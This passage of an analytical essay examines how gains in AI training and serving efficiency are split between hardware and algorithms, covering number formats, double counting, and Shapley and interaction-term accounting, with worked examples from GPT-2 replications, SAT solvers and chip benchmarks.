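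A second case shows how easily the choice of unit can affect a residual. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) compares OpenAI's 2019 training of GPT-2 XL, which cost about $50,000, with Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication, which cost $672. Gundlach divides the cost ratio by roughly 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations. This leaves a factor of about 2.25, which Gundlach attributes to better utilization and other gains that operation counts leave out.

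The hardware factor compares Google's TPU v3, which runs 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour, with the H100, which runs 1,979 trillion for $3.44 an hour. On these figures, the H100 does 11 times as many operations per dollar. But 1,979 trillion is its FP8 speed, and the replication probably ran in 16 bits, as most training did in 2024. With the H100's FP16 speed, the hardware factor is 5.5 and the residual is 4.5.

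Both versions multiply to the same total of 25. Pairing the residual of 4.5 with the hardware factor of 11 gives 50. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes through the data could be off by a factor of four, so the choice of format is only one of several large uncertainties in the residual.

### A rule for consistent accounting

These cases follow from one identity. For any unit of computing,

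total gain = (units per dollar, new ÷ old) × (units bought for the same result, old ÷ new)

Both factors can be measured in FP16 operations, bit-operations or any other unit, as long as they use the same one. The second factor has to count the capacity the developer pays for, including idle capacity.

Suppose the original run used 100 units of FP16 capacity. The new run takes 1/1.3 of the time on an equally priced chip, so it uses 77 units, and the algorithmic factor is 100 / 77 = 1.3. If capacity is instead counted in each chip's fastest format, the new chip supplies twice as many units per hour, so the run uses 154 units, and the algorithmic factor is 100 / 154 = 0.65. An operation count doesn't fit either version because it measures the work chips do, not the capacity they offer, so it needs a hardware factor that already allows for idle time.

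The rule for consistent accounting is therefore to choose the hardware factor according to how the algorithmic estimate was made:

| Algorithmic estimate | Hardware factor that goes with it |
|---|---|
| Operation count | Realized operations per dollar, in the formats that developers used |
| Compute multiplier in dollars for a change of format | Operations per dollar in the old format |
| Residual | The trend that the analyst divided by |
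| Total fall in cost | None |

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay written about four years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, pairs each of two measures of training compute with a matching efficiency gain. It multiplies the number of operations in a training run by the fall in operations needed for a given performance, and the amount of hardware by the fall in hardware needed. The essay measures hardware in GPU-hours converted at peak FP16 speed, so an hour on an H100 counts as 7.9 hours on a V100.

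It estimates that a developer could match GPT-3 with 170 times fewer operations, or 414 times less hardware. The difference comes from "hardware efficiency", which covers utilization and narrower number formats. OpenAI used only 19.6 per cent of its chips' peak speed when it trained GPT-3, which left a lot of room for improvement.

The essay also describes a hypothetical company that runs 50,000 H100s for 100 days at 50 per cent utilization. This run would use 267 times as much hardware as GPT-3's and perform 668 times as many operations. Multiplying each of these figures by each of the two efficiency estimates gives four values for the growth in effective compute.

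| Growth in resources | Times 170 (fewer operations) | Times 414 (less hardware) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, 668 | 114,000 | 277,000 |
| Hardware, 267 | 45,000 | 111,000 |

The consistent pairs give 114,000 and 111,000, which agree to within 3 per cent. The other two are wrong by a factor of about 2.5, one too high and the other too low. The estimates behind the table have wide error bars, but other numbers would produce the same pattern.

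FP8 training lets a chip do more operations per hour, so its speedup would be part of the growth in operations in one pair and part of the fall in hardware needed in the other. The essay also describes two gains that a developer could not combine. Lambda Labs, a cloud company, reported 60 per cent higher training efficiency in FP8, but FlashAttention 2, which offered a gain of similar size, did not yet support FP8. Multiplying the two gains would therefore overstate the total.

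### Byrnes's argument about developers' figures

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that the estimate of about fourfold a year in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* probably counts some gains twice. A fourfold yearly gain compounds to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer add up to less than tenfold. If he is right, most of the 16,000-fold gain would have to come from other sources.

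One candidate is what Byrnes calls optimizations, meaning work that fits a program to particular chips and a particular training setup, such as quantization, FlashAttention and ways of dividing work among chips. Optimizations cut costs without reducing the number of operations, and Byrnes thinks the saving could be 20-fold compared with a careless first version. But the gains are limited, because utilization cannot exceed 100 per cent and a number cannot have fewer than one bit.

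A developer who starts at 40 per cent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic could gain at most 40-fold, far less than 16,000. That limit combines 2.5-fold from reaching full utilization with 16-fold from cutting 16 bits to one, and it assumes that speed rises in exact proportion as the bits fall. Gundlach's analysis of a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s suggests that good software is already close to the limit on a given chip. Between 2024 and 2026, almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and gains that left the operation count unchanged came to only about 1.1-fold.

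Byrnes suspects that developers record the same kind of optimization again each time their hardware changes. Suppose Anthropic uses 60 per cent of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips. The connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore utilization to 60 per cent and record a compute multiplier of 1.5.

If the purchase doubled the number of chips, the company can do twice as many operations as before. An outsider who multiplies that doubling by 1.5 gets a threefold gain. Over seven such rounds, the factors of 1.5 would compound to an apparent 17-fold algorithmic gain, although utilization was 60 per cent at both the beginning and the end. Byrnes prefers to count this work as part of the growth in compute.

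Byrnes's other example is the chip with the 1.3-fold saving from more aggressive quantization. Anthropic's staff might record this saving as algorithmic progress, but an outsider would see a company switching to chips with a higher peak speed per dollar. Byrnes therefore assigns the gain to hardware.

This works only if the outsider's hardware trend includes the new format, in which case it shows the peak gain of 2.0 rather than 1.3. If the trend is measured in FP16, the hardware factor contains none of the saving, and removing the saving from the algorithmic side leaves it uncounted. Byrnes's breakdown of a fall in training costs, described below, uses Epoch AI's rate of 30 per cent a year, which leaves out FP8. So the example is a good reason to suspect double counting, but it doesn't settle where the gain belongs.

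#### What the fourfold figure covers

Amodei's essay can be read more charitably, with the fourfold figure as a total that already includes hardware gains. The essay lists new hardware among the sources of gain and later calls the fourfold rate the historical decrease in the cost curve. Amodei uses this rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was on trend, reasoning that a model about a year newer should cost three to four times less to train, and that DeepSeek-V3 should cost another two times less because it was somewhat worse. This calculation has no separate hardware factor.

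On this reading, Amodei does not count any gain twice, but a reader who multiplies the fourfold annual figure by a hardware trend does. If the trend is 49 per cent a year, the product is about sixfold a year, and a forecast based on it would be 3.3 times too high after three years. Dividing the fourfold figure by the hardware trend gives an algorithmic rate of about 2.7-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate from operation counts.

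Commenters on Byrnes's essay objected that Amodei was guessing the rate "today", not the average over seven years. If progress ran at Hernandez and Brown's 1.68-fold a year for six years and then reached fourfold in the seventh, the total gain would be about 90-fold. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold to fourfold, the total would be roughly 800-fold. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when easy improvements were more plentiful, and notes that three of Amodei's "very large" tenfold multipliers would already give a 1,000-fold gain. Another commenter replied that the number of researchers had grown since then.

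In the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, one commenter had assumed that compute multipliers include better data sets, and quoted the policy writer Dean W. Ball describing them that way. Byrnes does not find this in Amodei's wording. If the commenter is right, better data could account for much of the total, and there would be less reason to suspect double counting, because Byrnes reached that suspicion by ruling out other explanations.

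#### Flat utilization and new chips

Another commenter collected published figures for utilization in training: 30 per cent for a 2019 run on a single V100, 46 per cent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 55 per cent for MegaScale, a 2024 system. In the revised essay, Byrnes cited this change, which is less than twofold, as evidence that engineers work hard just to keep utilization from falling as clusters grow. However, the list omits GPT-3, which had a utilization of 19.6 per cent. Measured from that figure, utilization has at least doubled.

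The commenter's figure for Llama 4, 39 per cent, is "BF16-equivalent", which suggests that some of the run used narrower arithmetic. The same speed would be about 20 per cent of the H100's FP8 peak. The same run's utilization can therefore look unchanged from earlier runs or half as high, depending on which format's peak speed it is measured against. An analyst who assumes utilization is always about 40 per cent of the fastest format's peak will overestimate the operations in newer runs.

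Two commenters pointed out that software and chips change together. One wrote that engineers have to optimize again for each new chip, and that using a chip's new features is itself an optimization, so software gains are very hard to separate from hardware gains. The other wrote that a 2018 processor is of little use for running an 8-bit model. That comment is right about arithmetic but less true of generating text for a few users at a time, where memory is the limit.

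### The cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes tests the argument on a case with unusually good records. In Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), nanochat, a small open-source program, trains a model that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took OpenAI 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Nanochat's run took about three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

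Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without giving them separate numbers. Byrnes proposes a split that multiplies to 600:

| Source of the fall in cost | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a published trend, 30 per cent a year for seven years. Byrnes chose the others as plausible values and did not check them in detail, so they show only that a modest rate of algorithmic progress can fit the total. The data factor is high because nanochat trains on carefully filtered educational text, which suits CORE's tests of knowledge and reasoning.

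The prices and speeds of the actual chips support the hardware factor. At $3 an hour and 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, an H100 delivers 6.3 times as many operations per dollar as a TPU v3 at $8 an hour and 420 trillion. Using the H100's FP8 speed would raise the factor to 12.6 and reduce the gain left for everything else from 94-fold to 47-fold.

The FP16 figure fits this case better because the $73 run did not use FP8. Karpathy's project added FP8 training a few days later, and the next run took 2.91 hours instead of 3.04, about 4 per cent less. Other settings also changed, so the difference does not isolate the effect of FP8, but it is far smaller than the doubling in peak speed.

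Even with hardware gains included, the 2.5-fold yearly fall in cost is slower than Amodei's fourfold figure. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and some innovations save much more in large runs.

### How large the error can be

The largest plausible error from precision depends on how often bit widths halve. The fastest widely supported format went from 32 bits in 2012 to 4 bits in 2024, which is three halvings, or one every four years. If speed is inversely proportional to width, each halving doubles the speed, so lower precision raises speed by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 19 per cent, a year.

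The actual speedup can be larger or smaller than assumed. New formats often arrive with new circuits, as FP16 did with tensor cores, and Epoch AI estimates that gain at about tenfold instead of twofold. The next table shows the gap that has opened between the fastest-format trend and the FP16 trend since the V100, whose fastest format was FP16.

| Chip | Year | Fastest-format speed relative to FP16 | Growth per year since 2017 |
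|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 4 | 59% |
| H100 | 2022 | 2 | 15% |
| GB200 | 2024 | 4 | 22% |
| GB300 | 2025 | 6 | 25% |
| Rubin | 2026 | 8.75 | 27% |

Over the longer periods, the gap has grown by 22 to 27 per cent a year, somewhat more than the simple rule gives. The A100's high figure comes from its four-bit integer mode, which the H100 dropped.

Realized gains are smaller than peak gains, so missing a precision gain is usually a smaller mistake than counting it twice at peak. If each halving of precision speeds up training by about 1.36 times, as Luo and colleagues measured for FP8, a forecast that omits the gain is about 8 per cent a year too low. For serving, the shortfall can be closer to the full 19 per cent.

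An error of 19 per cent a year is large compared with the hardware trends. On a logarithmic scale, it is about two thirds as large as growth of 30 per cent a year and 44 per cent as large as the 49 per cent that Epoch AI finds for bit-operations. When it announced its hardware database, Epoch AI put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20 per cent a year, before the gains from tensor cores and narrower formats. Anyone studying hardware progress alone has to state the number format.

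Algorithmic progress is much faster than hardware progress, so the same error matters less for it. If a threefold yearly rate includes a 19 per cent gain that the hardware trend also includes, the corrected rate is 3 / 1.19, or about 2.5. The sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores would fall to about 5. Both corrections are much smaller than the differences between published estimates.

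The effect on a forecast is also moderate. A forecaster who multiplies annual hardware growth of 1.49-fold by algorithmic growth of 3-fold expects effective compute to rise about 4.5-fold a year at constant spending, and 100-fold in 3.1 years. If both factors include the same 19 per cent precision gain, the true rate is about 3.8-fold a year and the 100-fold increase takes 3.5 years, about five months longer.

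Extrapolating precision gains over long periods can overstate them, because number formats cannot shrink below one bit. The two halvings left below four bits would take eight years at the historical pace and raise speed at most fourfold under the simple rule, whereas extending the 19 per cent annual gain for ten years would give a 5.7-fold increase. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* predicts that the gains will end earlier, because at some point a narrower format loses too much accuracy to be worth using.

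## Rules for dividing a joint gain

Pairing each algorithmic estimate with the right hardware factor keeps the total correct, but it doesn't determine how much of a joint gain to attribute to the chip and how much to the method. Several rules for dividing the gain can give very different answers from the same measurements.

### The grid and four rules

Suppose a new chip costs the same as the old one, is 2.5 times as fast in FP16 and adds native four-bit circuits. Researchers have also found a way to train in four bits without losing quality. Their method gives no speedup on the old chip, because the arithmetic still runs on 16-bit circuits. On the new chip, it raises the speed from 2.5 to 4 times that of the old chip.

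| Speed | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1 | 1 |
| New chip | 2.5 | 4 |

The total gain is fourfold. Under the hardware-first rule, the chip changes before the method, so the chip gets a factor of 2.5 and the method gets 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. The method-first rule reverses the order, so the method gets a factor of 1 and the chip gets 4. The joint gain goes to whichever factor changes last, so the hardware-first rule gives the method more credit.

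Another option is to give each factor only what it achieves alone and to report the rest as an interaction term:

interaction = (both × neither) / (chip alone × method alone) = (4 × 1) / (2.5 × 1) = 1.6

An interaction of 1 means the two gains multiply. Above 1, the chip and the method each make the other more effective. Below 1, their gains overlap, as they would if both fixed the same problem.

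The Shapley split averages each factor's contribution over the two orders in which the factors can be added. Because the gains multiply, the right average is a geometric mean. This credits the chip with √(2.5 × 4) = 3.16 and the method with √(1 × 1.6) = 1.26. Dividing the interaction term equally gives the same result, since 2.5 × √1.6 is also 3.16.

| Rule | Chip | Method | Interaction | Chip's share on a logarithmic scale |
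|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 2.5 | 1.6 | – | 66% |
| Method first | 4 | 1 | – | 100% |
| Interaction term | 2.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 66%, with 34% undivided |
| Shapley split | 3.16 | 1.26 | – | 83% |

The factors in every row multiply to 4, so speed measurements cannot determine which rule is right. People who prefer different rules disagree about what credit means.

### Credit the chip

The method is useless without four-bit circuits, while the chip is useful even without the method. A method is also easier to copy than a chip. Once researchers publish it, anyone with the right chip can try it, but each user still has to pay for the chip.

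The economist Robert Solow's early growth accounting assumed that technical change makes old and new machines alike more productive, which economists call disembodied technical change. *Investment and Technical Progress* (1960) instead assumed that each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built. This is embodied technical change, and an economy gets it only by buying new equipment. Four-bit circuits are an example. GPTQ is an example of disembodied change, because it cut the cost of serving models on A100s that companies already owned.

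Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, put both kinds of change into one model:

output = z × F(capital, labour)

next year's capital = surviving capital + q × investment

F describes how capital and labour combine to make output. A rise in z makes everything more productive, while a rise in q means that the same investment buys more effective equipment. Greenwood and colleagues inferred q from the fall in the quality-adjusted price of equipment relative to consumer goods, and concluded that rises in q produced about 60 per cent of the growth in US output per hour after the Second World War. Charles Hulten (1992), in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital*, had attributed about 20 per cent of the unexplained growth in US manufacturing to embodied technical change. The percentages are shares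 of different totals, and Hulten adjusted output for the quality of new equipment, whereas Greenwood and colleagues measured it in consumer goods.

For AI chips, q corresponds to price-performance. If an analyst measures it in FP16, q rises by a factor of 2.5 and the joint gain of 1.6 goes into z. If the analyst measures it by how much training the chip can do with the best current methods, q rises by a factor of 4 and z does not change. The economic theory is a good reason to give better equipment its own factor, but it doesn't provide a way to rate equipment whose quality depends on what its users know.

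### Credit the method

Chips often arrive before developers can use all their features, as happened with the H100 and FP8 training. In the grid, a developer who owns the new chip already has a speed of 2.5. The speed rises to 4 once the training method works, a year or two later, on the same chip. A rule that credits whatever changed between two measurements would therefore attribute this 1.6-fold gain to the method.

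Results on a single chip support this view. Hu's fastest four-bit training code got a much larger speedup than NVIDIA's standard library on the same circuits, so the difference came from software and the choice of four-bit format. Crediting the whole gain to the chip cannot explain why another buyer of that chip gets much less.

This argument is weak because the order can be reversed. Micikevicius and colleagues tested FP8 training by emulation before most chips could compute in FP8. For a developer who already had their method, the new chip arrived last, so by the same reasoning it would earn the joint gain. The division would then depend on which team finished first. Chip designers also add circuits for narrow formats partly because they have seen research suggesting that models will work in them, so the method has some influence on the chip even when developers get the method later.

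### Report an interaction term

In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied why factories tend to adopt flexible machinery, computer-aided design, short production runs and low inventories together. They called such activities complements, meaning that doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another. For a grid with two factors, the condition is:

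both − method alone ≥ chip alone − neither

In the example, the new chip adds 4 − 1 = 3 units of speed for a developer who has the method and 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 for one who doesn't, so the chip and the method are complements.

When a chip and a method are complements, dividing the gain between them can hide the fact that neither is worth adopting alone. Suppose the new chip costs 2.6 times as much per hour as the old one. Buying it without the method gives 2.5 / 2.6 = 0.96 times the speed per dollar, which is a small loss. Developing the method without the chip costs salaries and gains nothing. Doing both gives 4 / 2.6 = 1.54 times the speed per dollar. A company that tried one change at a time would reject both and miss a gain of 54 per cent. Reporting the interaction of 1.6 on its own line shows that part of the gain depends on making both changes.

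The drawback of this rule is that it leaves a third factor, the interaction term, that nobody can easily forecast. Analysts have long records of chip prices and operation counts, but no comparable record of interaction terms. The term also depends on whether gains are multiplied or added. If a chip alone doubles speed, a method alone triples it and the pair increases it sixfold, the interaction is 1 when gains multiply, which means there is no interaction. When gains add, the chip contributes 1 unit of the original speed, the method contributes 2 and the pair contributes 5, which leaves an interaction of 2 units. A claim that two factors interact therefore means little unless the analyst says whether the gains should add or multiply.

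### Refuse to divide

The geneticist Richard Lewontin rejected such divisions in a 1974 article about genes and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). He uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks does not show who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is impossible to say how much of a single outcome each one produced.

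A similar example, often credited to the psychologist Donald Hebb, is the question of whether a rectangle's width or height contributes more to its area. A rectangle 5 metres wide and 4 metres high has an area of 20 square metres, none of which can be attributed to the width alone.

A joint gain is easier to divide when each change has the same effect whether or not the other has been made. Doubling a rectangle's width and tripling its height, for example, multiplies its area by 2 and by 3 in either order. Studies of AI progress rely on this property when they multiply a hardware trend by an algorithmic one. In the grid, the factors depend on the order, because the method multiplies speed by 1 on the old chip and by 1.6 on the new one.

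Biologists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing variation across a population instead of dividing a single outcome. Lewontin objects that the answer then depends on which combinations are common. The same is true of chips. In a fleet of 90 old chips and 10 new ones, the four-bit method raises total speed from 115 to 130, or 13 per cent. With the same method and the same two kinds of chip, a fleet of 10 old and 90 new goes from 235 to 370, or 57 per cent.

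Lewontin recommends studying the full table of outcomes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. For a joint gain, this means publishing the table without dividing the gain. Lewontin allows an exception only when the factors do not interact, so that each has the same effect whatever the level of the other. Otherwise, Lewontin suggests that geneticists "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

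Not all philosophers go that far. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that it makes no sense to favour one of two entangled causes in a single case, but argues that one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population. By analogy, differences between chips could explain more of the spread in training costs across companies than differences in method, even if no single company's gain can be divided.

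### Testing the Shapley split

Erdil and Besiroglu used a Shapley split to divide progress in image classification, and Epoch AI summarizes the result as about 45 per cent from more compute, 45 per cent from better algorithms and 10 per cent from more data. Ho and colleagues applied the same tool to language models. Its appeal comes from a proof that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. Shapley showed that only one division satisfies a short list of conditions, usually stated as four. For gains that multiply, they are:

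- The factors' shares multiply to the total gain.
- Two factors that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- A factor that never makes any difference gets a share of 1.
- If a gain is the product of two separate gains, such as one in arithmetic and one in communication, dividing each and multiplying the shares gives the same result as dividing the whole.

The hardware-first and method-first rules meet all of these conditions except equal treatment, so anyone who accepts the other three has to decide whether equal treatment is fair. Equal treatment seems reasonable when only the speeds in the grid are known. It is less convincing if one factor took ten years and billions of dollars to develop and the other took a small team a few months.

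#### The choice of scale

The same grid can give different Shapley shares depending on which quantity the analyst divides. The running times in the four cells are 1, 0.4, 1 and 0.25, the inverse of the speeds.

| What the analyst divides | Chip's share | Method's share |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 extra units of speed | 75% | 25% |
| The fourfold gain, on a logarithmic scale | 83% | 17% |
| The 0.75 saved in cost | 90% | 10% |

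The method looks least important when the gain is measured in cost, because the chip has already removed most of the cost before the method is applied. Estimates of effective compute multiply their factors, so the logarithmic scale suits them best. A finance department that wants to know where its savings came from would have good reason to choose the last row.

#### The number of factors

The Shapley split also depends on how many factors the analyst names. Suppose the method consists of a training recipe for the four-bit format and new kernels, the low-level routines that run matrix multiplications on the chip. Suppose also that neither is useful without the other. The last 1.6-fold gain then requires the chip, the recipe and the kernels, and whichever is added last gets credit for the whole 1.6. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1.6^(1/3), or 1.17. The chip also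 gets credit for the 2.5-fold gain it achieves alone.

| Factors named | Chip in total | Method in total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip; method | 3.16 | 1.26 |
| Chip; format recipe; kernel software | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Four-bit circuits; rest of the chip; method | 3.42 | 1.17 |

In the last row the analyst splits the chip instead, assuming that the four-bit circuits are useless without the faster memory and connections around them. The speeds have not changed, but the chip's credit varies from 2.92 to 3.42. If the analyst names nine parts of the method and the gain needs all of them, the chip's credit falls to 2.62, close to the 2.5 of the hardware-first rule. Someone who wants to promote algorithms can therefore raise their credit just by describing them in more detail.

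In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a fix that sorts the factors into groups, divides the gain between the groups, and then divides each group's share among its members. With the format recipe and the kernels in one group, the chip gets 3.16 again, and the recipe and the kernels get 1.12 each. The split between the chip and the method no longer depends on how finely the analyst describes each side. The analyst must still decide which side each factor belongs to, which can be hard for kernels that a chip maker's own engineers write for one chip.

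#### Cells that nobody has run

The Shapley split needs a measurement for every combination of old and new factors, which means four measurements for two factors, eight for three and 1,024 for ten. With two factors, the hardware-first rule needs only three measurements, because it never uses the new method on the old chip. That measurement is often missing, because few people have a reason to run software for new circuits on a chip that lacks them.

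Kadvani and colleagues searched for public timings, up to October 2026, of seven popular models with 9 to 20 billion parameters. They found four groups of timings, each for a different model with its own baseline. No model had timings on two generations of chip, so the data cannot fill even one grid.

### The time leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new software and hardware for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor and a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the number of formulas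 solved, summed over the three solvers in each group, so the maximum is 600.

| Formulas solved | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 158 | 281 |
| 2019 computer | 240 | 573 |

Fichte and colleagues compared old solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one. The new solvers had the higher total, 281 to 240, but each group had 124 when the researchers counted the formulas that at least one of its solvers had solved. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

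The combinations of computer and solvers left out of the time leap contest are just as informative. Changing the computer first credits it with a 1.52-fold gain and the solvers with a 2.39-fold gain. Changing the solvers first credits them with 1.78 and the computer with 2.04, so the order determines which factor looks more important. The interaction is 1.34, and the Shapley split credits the computer with 1.76 and the solvers with 2.06. With two factors, the Shapley split always ranks them the same way as the time leap contest, because each factor gets half of the interaction.

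In plain counts, the interaction accounts for half of the improvement, compared with 23 per cent on a logarithmic scale. The new computer alone solved 82 more formulas and the new solvers alone solved 123 more, but together they solved 415 more. The joint gain may be larger still, because the best combination solved 573 formulas, which is close to the maximum.

Part of the interaction probably comes from solvers written for modern computers. MapleSat, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved 195 formulas on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where Glucose, an older solver, solved 106. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected MapleSat's data structures and its tuning for modern hardware. The new hardware also helped the old solvers unequally. Siege went from 37 formulas to 93, while Grasp went from 73 to 76 despite twenty years of faster processors.

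Running the mixed cells required compromises that would also arise with AI chips. One old solver would not run on a current version of Linux. Others crashed or solved fewer formulas as 64-bit programs, so the team compiled them for 32 bits. Every cell used a recent operating system because old versions lack drivers for new machines, so even the "old" column includes some software progress. Fichte and colleagues also decided against an open contest, because developers would then tune their new solvers for the old computer, and the result in a mixed cell depends on how hard people try to make it work.

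Other comparisons assume that the interaction is 1. In a 2022 study described by Ho and colleagues, Koch and others found that the algorithms in programs that solve linear optimization problems had become 9 times faster in about two decades. They multiplied this by a 20-fold gain from hardware to get 180. For a harder class of problems, they multiplied gains of 50 and 20 to get 1,000. If optimization software interacts with hardware as SAT solvers do, these totals are too low.

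### A complete grid for a language model

Kurtić and colleagues measured all four cells by serving Llama 3.1 70B in BF16 and in eight bits on two generations of NVIDIA chips. The table shows queries per second on four chips for one of their seven tasks, answering questions from documents supplied with the prompt.

| Queries per second | BF16 | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Four H100s | 8.0 | 14.3 |

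The total gain is 4.33-fold. The H100 alone gives 2.42 and eight-bit serving alone gives 1.85, which multiply to 4.48. The interaction is therefore 0.97, so the choice of rule makes little difference. All the rules give the chip between 2.34 and 2.42, and the method between 1.79 and 1.85.

The other six tasks are similar on average but vary more. The interaction is within 1 per cent of 1 for chat and instruction following. It is 1.15 for code completion and 0.77 for writing documentation, where the eight-bit format helped much more on the A100 than on the H100. Kurtić and colleagues round their speeds to one decimal place, which adds noise for the slowest tasks.

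The interaction is small because both chips compute quickly in eight bits. Kurtić and colleagues used INT8 on the A100 and FP8 on the H100, so the grid is complete if "the new method" means serving in eight bits. If it means serving in FP8, the A100 cell is empty, because that chip can store weights in FP8 but cannot compute in it.

Kadvani and colleagues list a speedup of 1.52 from storing a 14-billion-parameter model's weights in eight bits on an A100 that serves one request at a time using 16-bit arithmetic. With many requests at once, the speedup should be much closer to 1. The interaction in the FP8 grid would be 1.2 if the A100 speedup is 1.5 and 1.8 if there is none. In the second case, the Shapley split would give the chip 3.24 and the method 1.34. Whether eight-bit serving counts as a joint gain therefore depends on how narrowly the analyst defines the method.

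### Grids from 2026 with a missing cell

Four-bit arithmetic on the H200 can't be relabelled this way, because that chip has no fast four-bit circuits of any kind. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, runs an open benchmark, InferenceX, that repeatedly times models on different chips. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports timings from May 2026 for Moonshot's trillion-parameter models, which Moonshot releases with INT4 weights. The table gives the cost per million tokens when each user receives 40 tokens a second.

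| Cost per million tokens | INT4 weights | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | $0.453 | not run |
| B200 | $0.397 | $0.154 |

The B200 alone cuts the cost by a factor of 1.14, and NVFP4 then cuts it by another factor of 2.58, for a total of 2.94. SemiAnalysis says the H200 cannot run the NVFP4 version at full speed because it lacks four-bit circuits. The H200 could still store NVFP4 weights and expand them to 16 bits before multiplying, as it already does with INT4. Since the two formats take up about the same space, the H200's cost with NVFP4 would probably be close to its existing cost with INT4. A reasonable guess is therefore that NVFP4 alone cuts the cost by a factor of 1, which is no gain.

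The table applies the four rules to this grid and to the Llama one.

| Rule | Llama 70B, A100 to H100: chip | Method | Interaction | Kimi, H200 to B200: chip | Method | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 2.42 | 1.79 | – | 1.14 | 2.58 | – |
| Method first | 2.34 | 1.85 | – | 2.94 | 1 | – |
| Interaction term | 2.42 | 1.85 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1 | 2.58 |
| Shapley split | 2.38 | 1.82 | – | 1.83 | 1.61 | – |

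For Kimi, the chip's factor ranges from 1.14 to 2.94 depending on the rule. At 60 tokens per second per user, the B200 costs almost the same per token as the H200 in INT4, and NVFP4 then cuts the cost by a factor of 2.74. The chip alone gains almost nothing and the method alone is assumed to gain nothing, so the Shapley split gives each a factor of 1.66.

The Llama figures are speeds per chip, while the Kimi figures are costs, which include the B200's higher hourly price. Price scales both cells in a chip's row equally, so it changes the chip's factor under every rule but not the method's factor or the interaction. The chip's Kimi factors would all be 1.38 times as large if measured per chip instead of per dollar.

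SemiAnalysis credits the whole threefold saving to the B200's memory and four-bit circuits, but its acknowledgements also thank the vLLM project and NVIDIA's kernel engineers for the software that runs NVFP4. The comparison also changes the number of chips along with the number format, since the INT4 tests used eight B200s and nearly all the NVFP4 tests used four. In the one setting where both ran on eight B200s, with four requests at a time, NVFP4 was only 19 per cent faster per chip. On four chips it was 112 per cent faster than INT4 was on eight. According to SemiAnalysis, an INT4 model would also fit on four B200s, so testing INT4 on four chips might have shifted some of the gain from the format to the new chip.

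#### When the guess matters

The missing cell is harder to guess for GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, because its older version uses FP8. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* splits the gain using the hardware-first rule. At 80 tokens a second per user, moving from the H200 to the B200 in FP8 multiplies performance per dollar by 1.22, and switching to NVFP4 multiplies it by another 2.98, for a total gain of 3.65 times.

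An H200 could also have stored GLM-5's weights in four bits. This would have halved the bytes it read per token, and SemiAnalysis believes that memory, not arithmetic, is the main limit at this speed. The gain could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of two.

| Assumed gain from four-bit weights on the H200 | Interaction | Shapley: chip | Shapley: method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 2.98 | 2.11 | 1.73 |
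| 1.5 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 2.44 |

Which factor gets more credit under the Shapley split changes as the guess rises, so the split cannot be used to determine which contributed more until someone runs the test. The hardware-first figures do not depend on the guess, because they do not use the missing cell, but they do change with the operating point. At 25 tokens a second, the chip contributes 1.34 and the format 2.41, and at 84 tokens a second, the chip contributes 1.19 and the format 3.07.

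#### Software inside the hardware step

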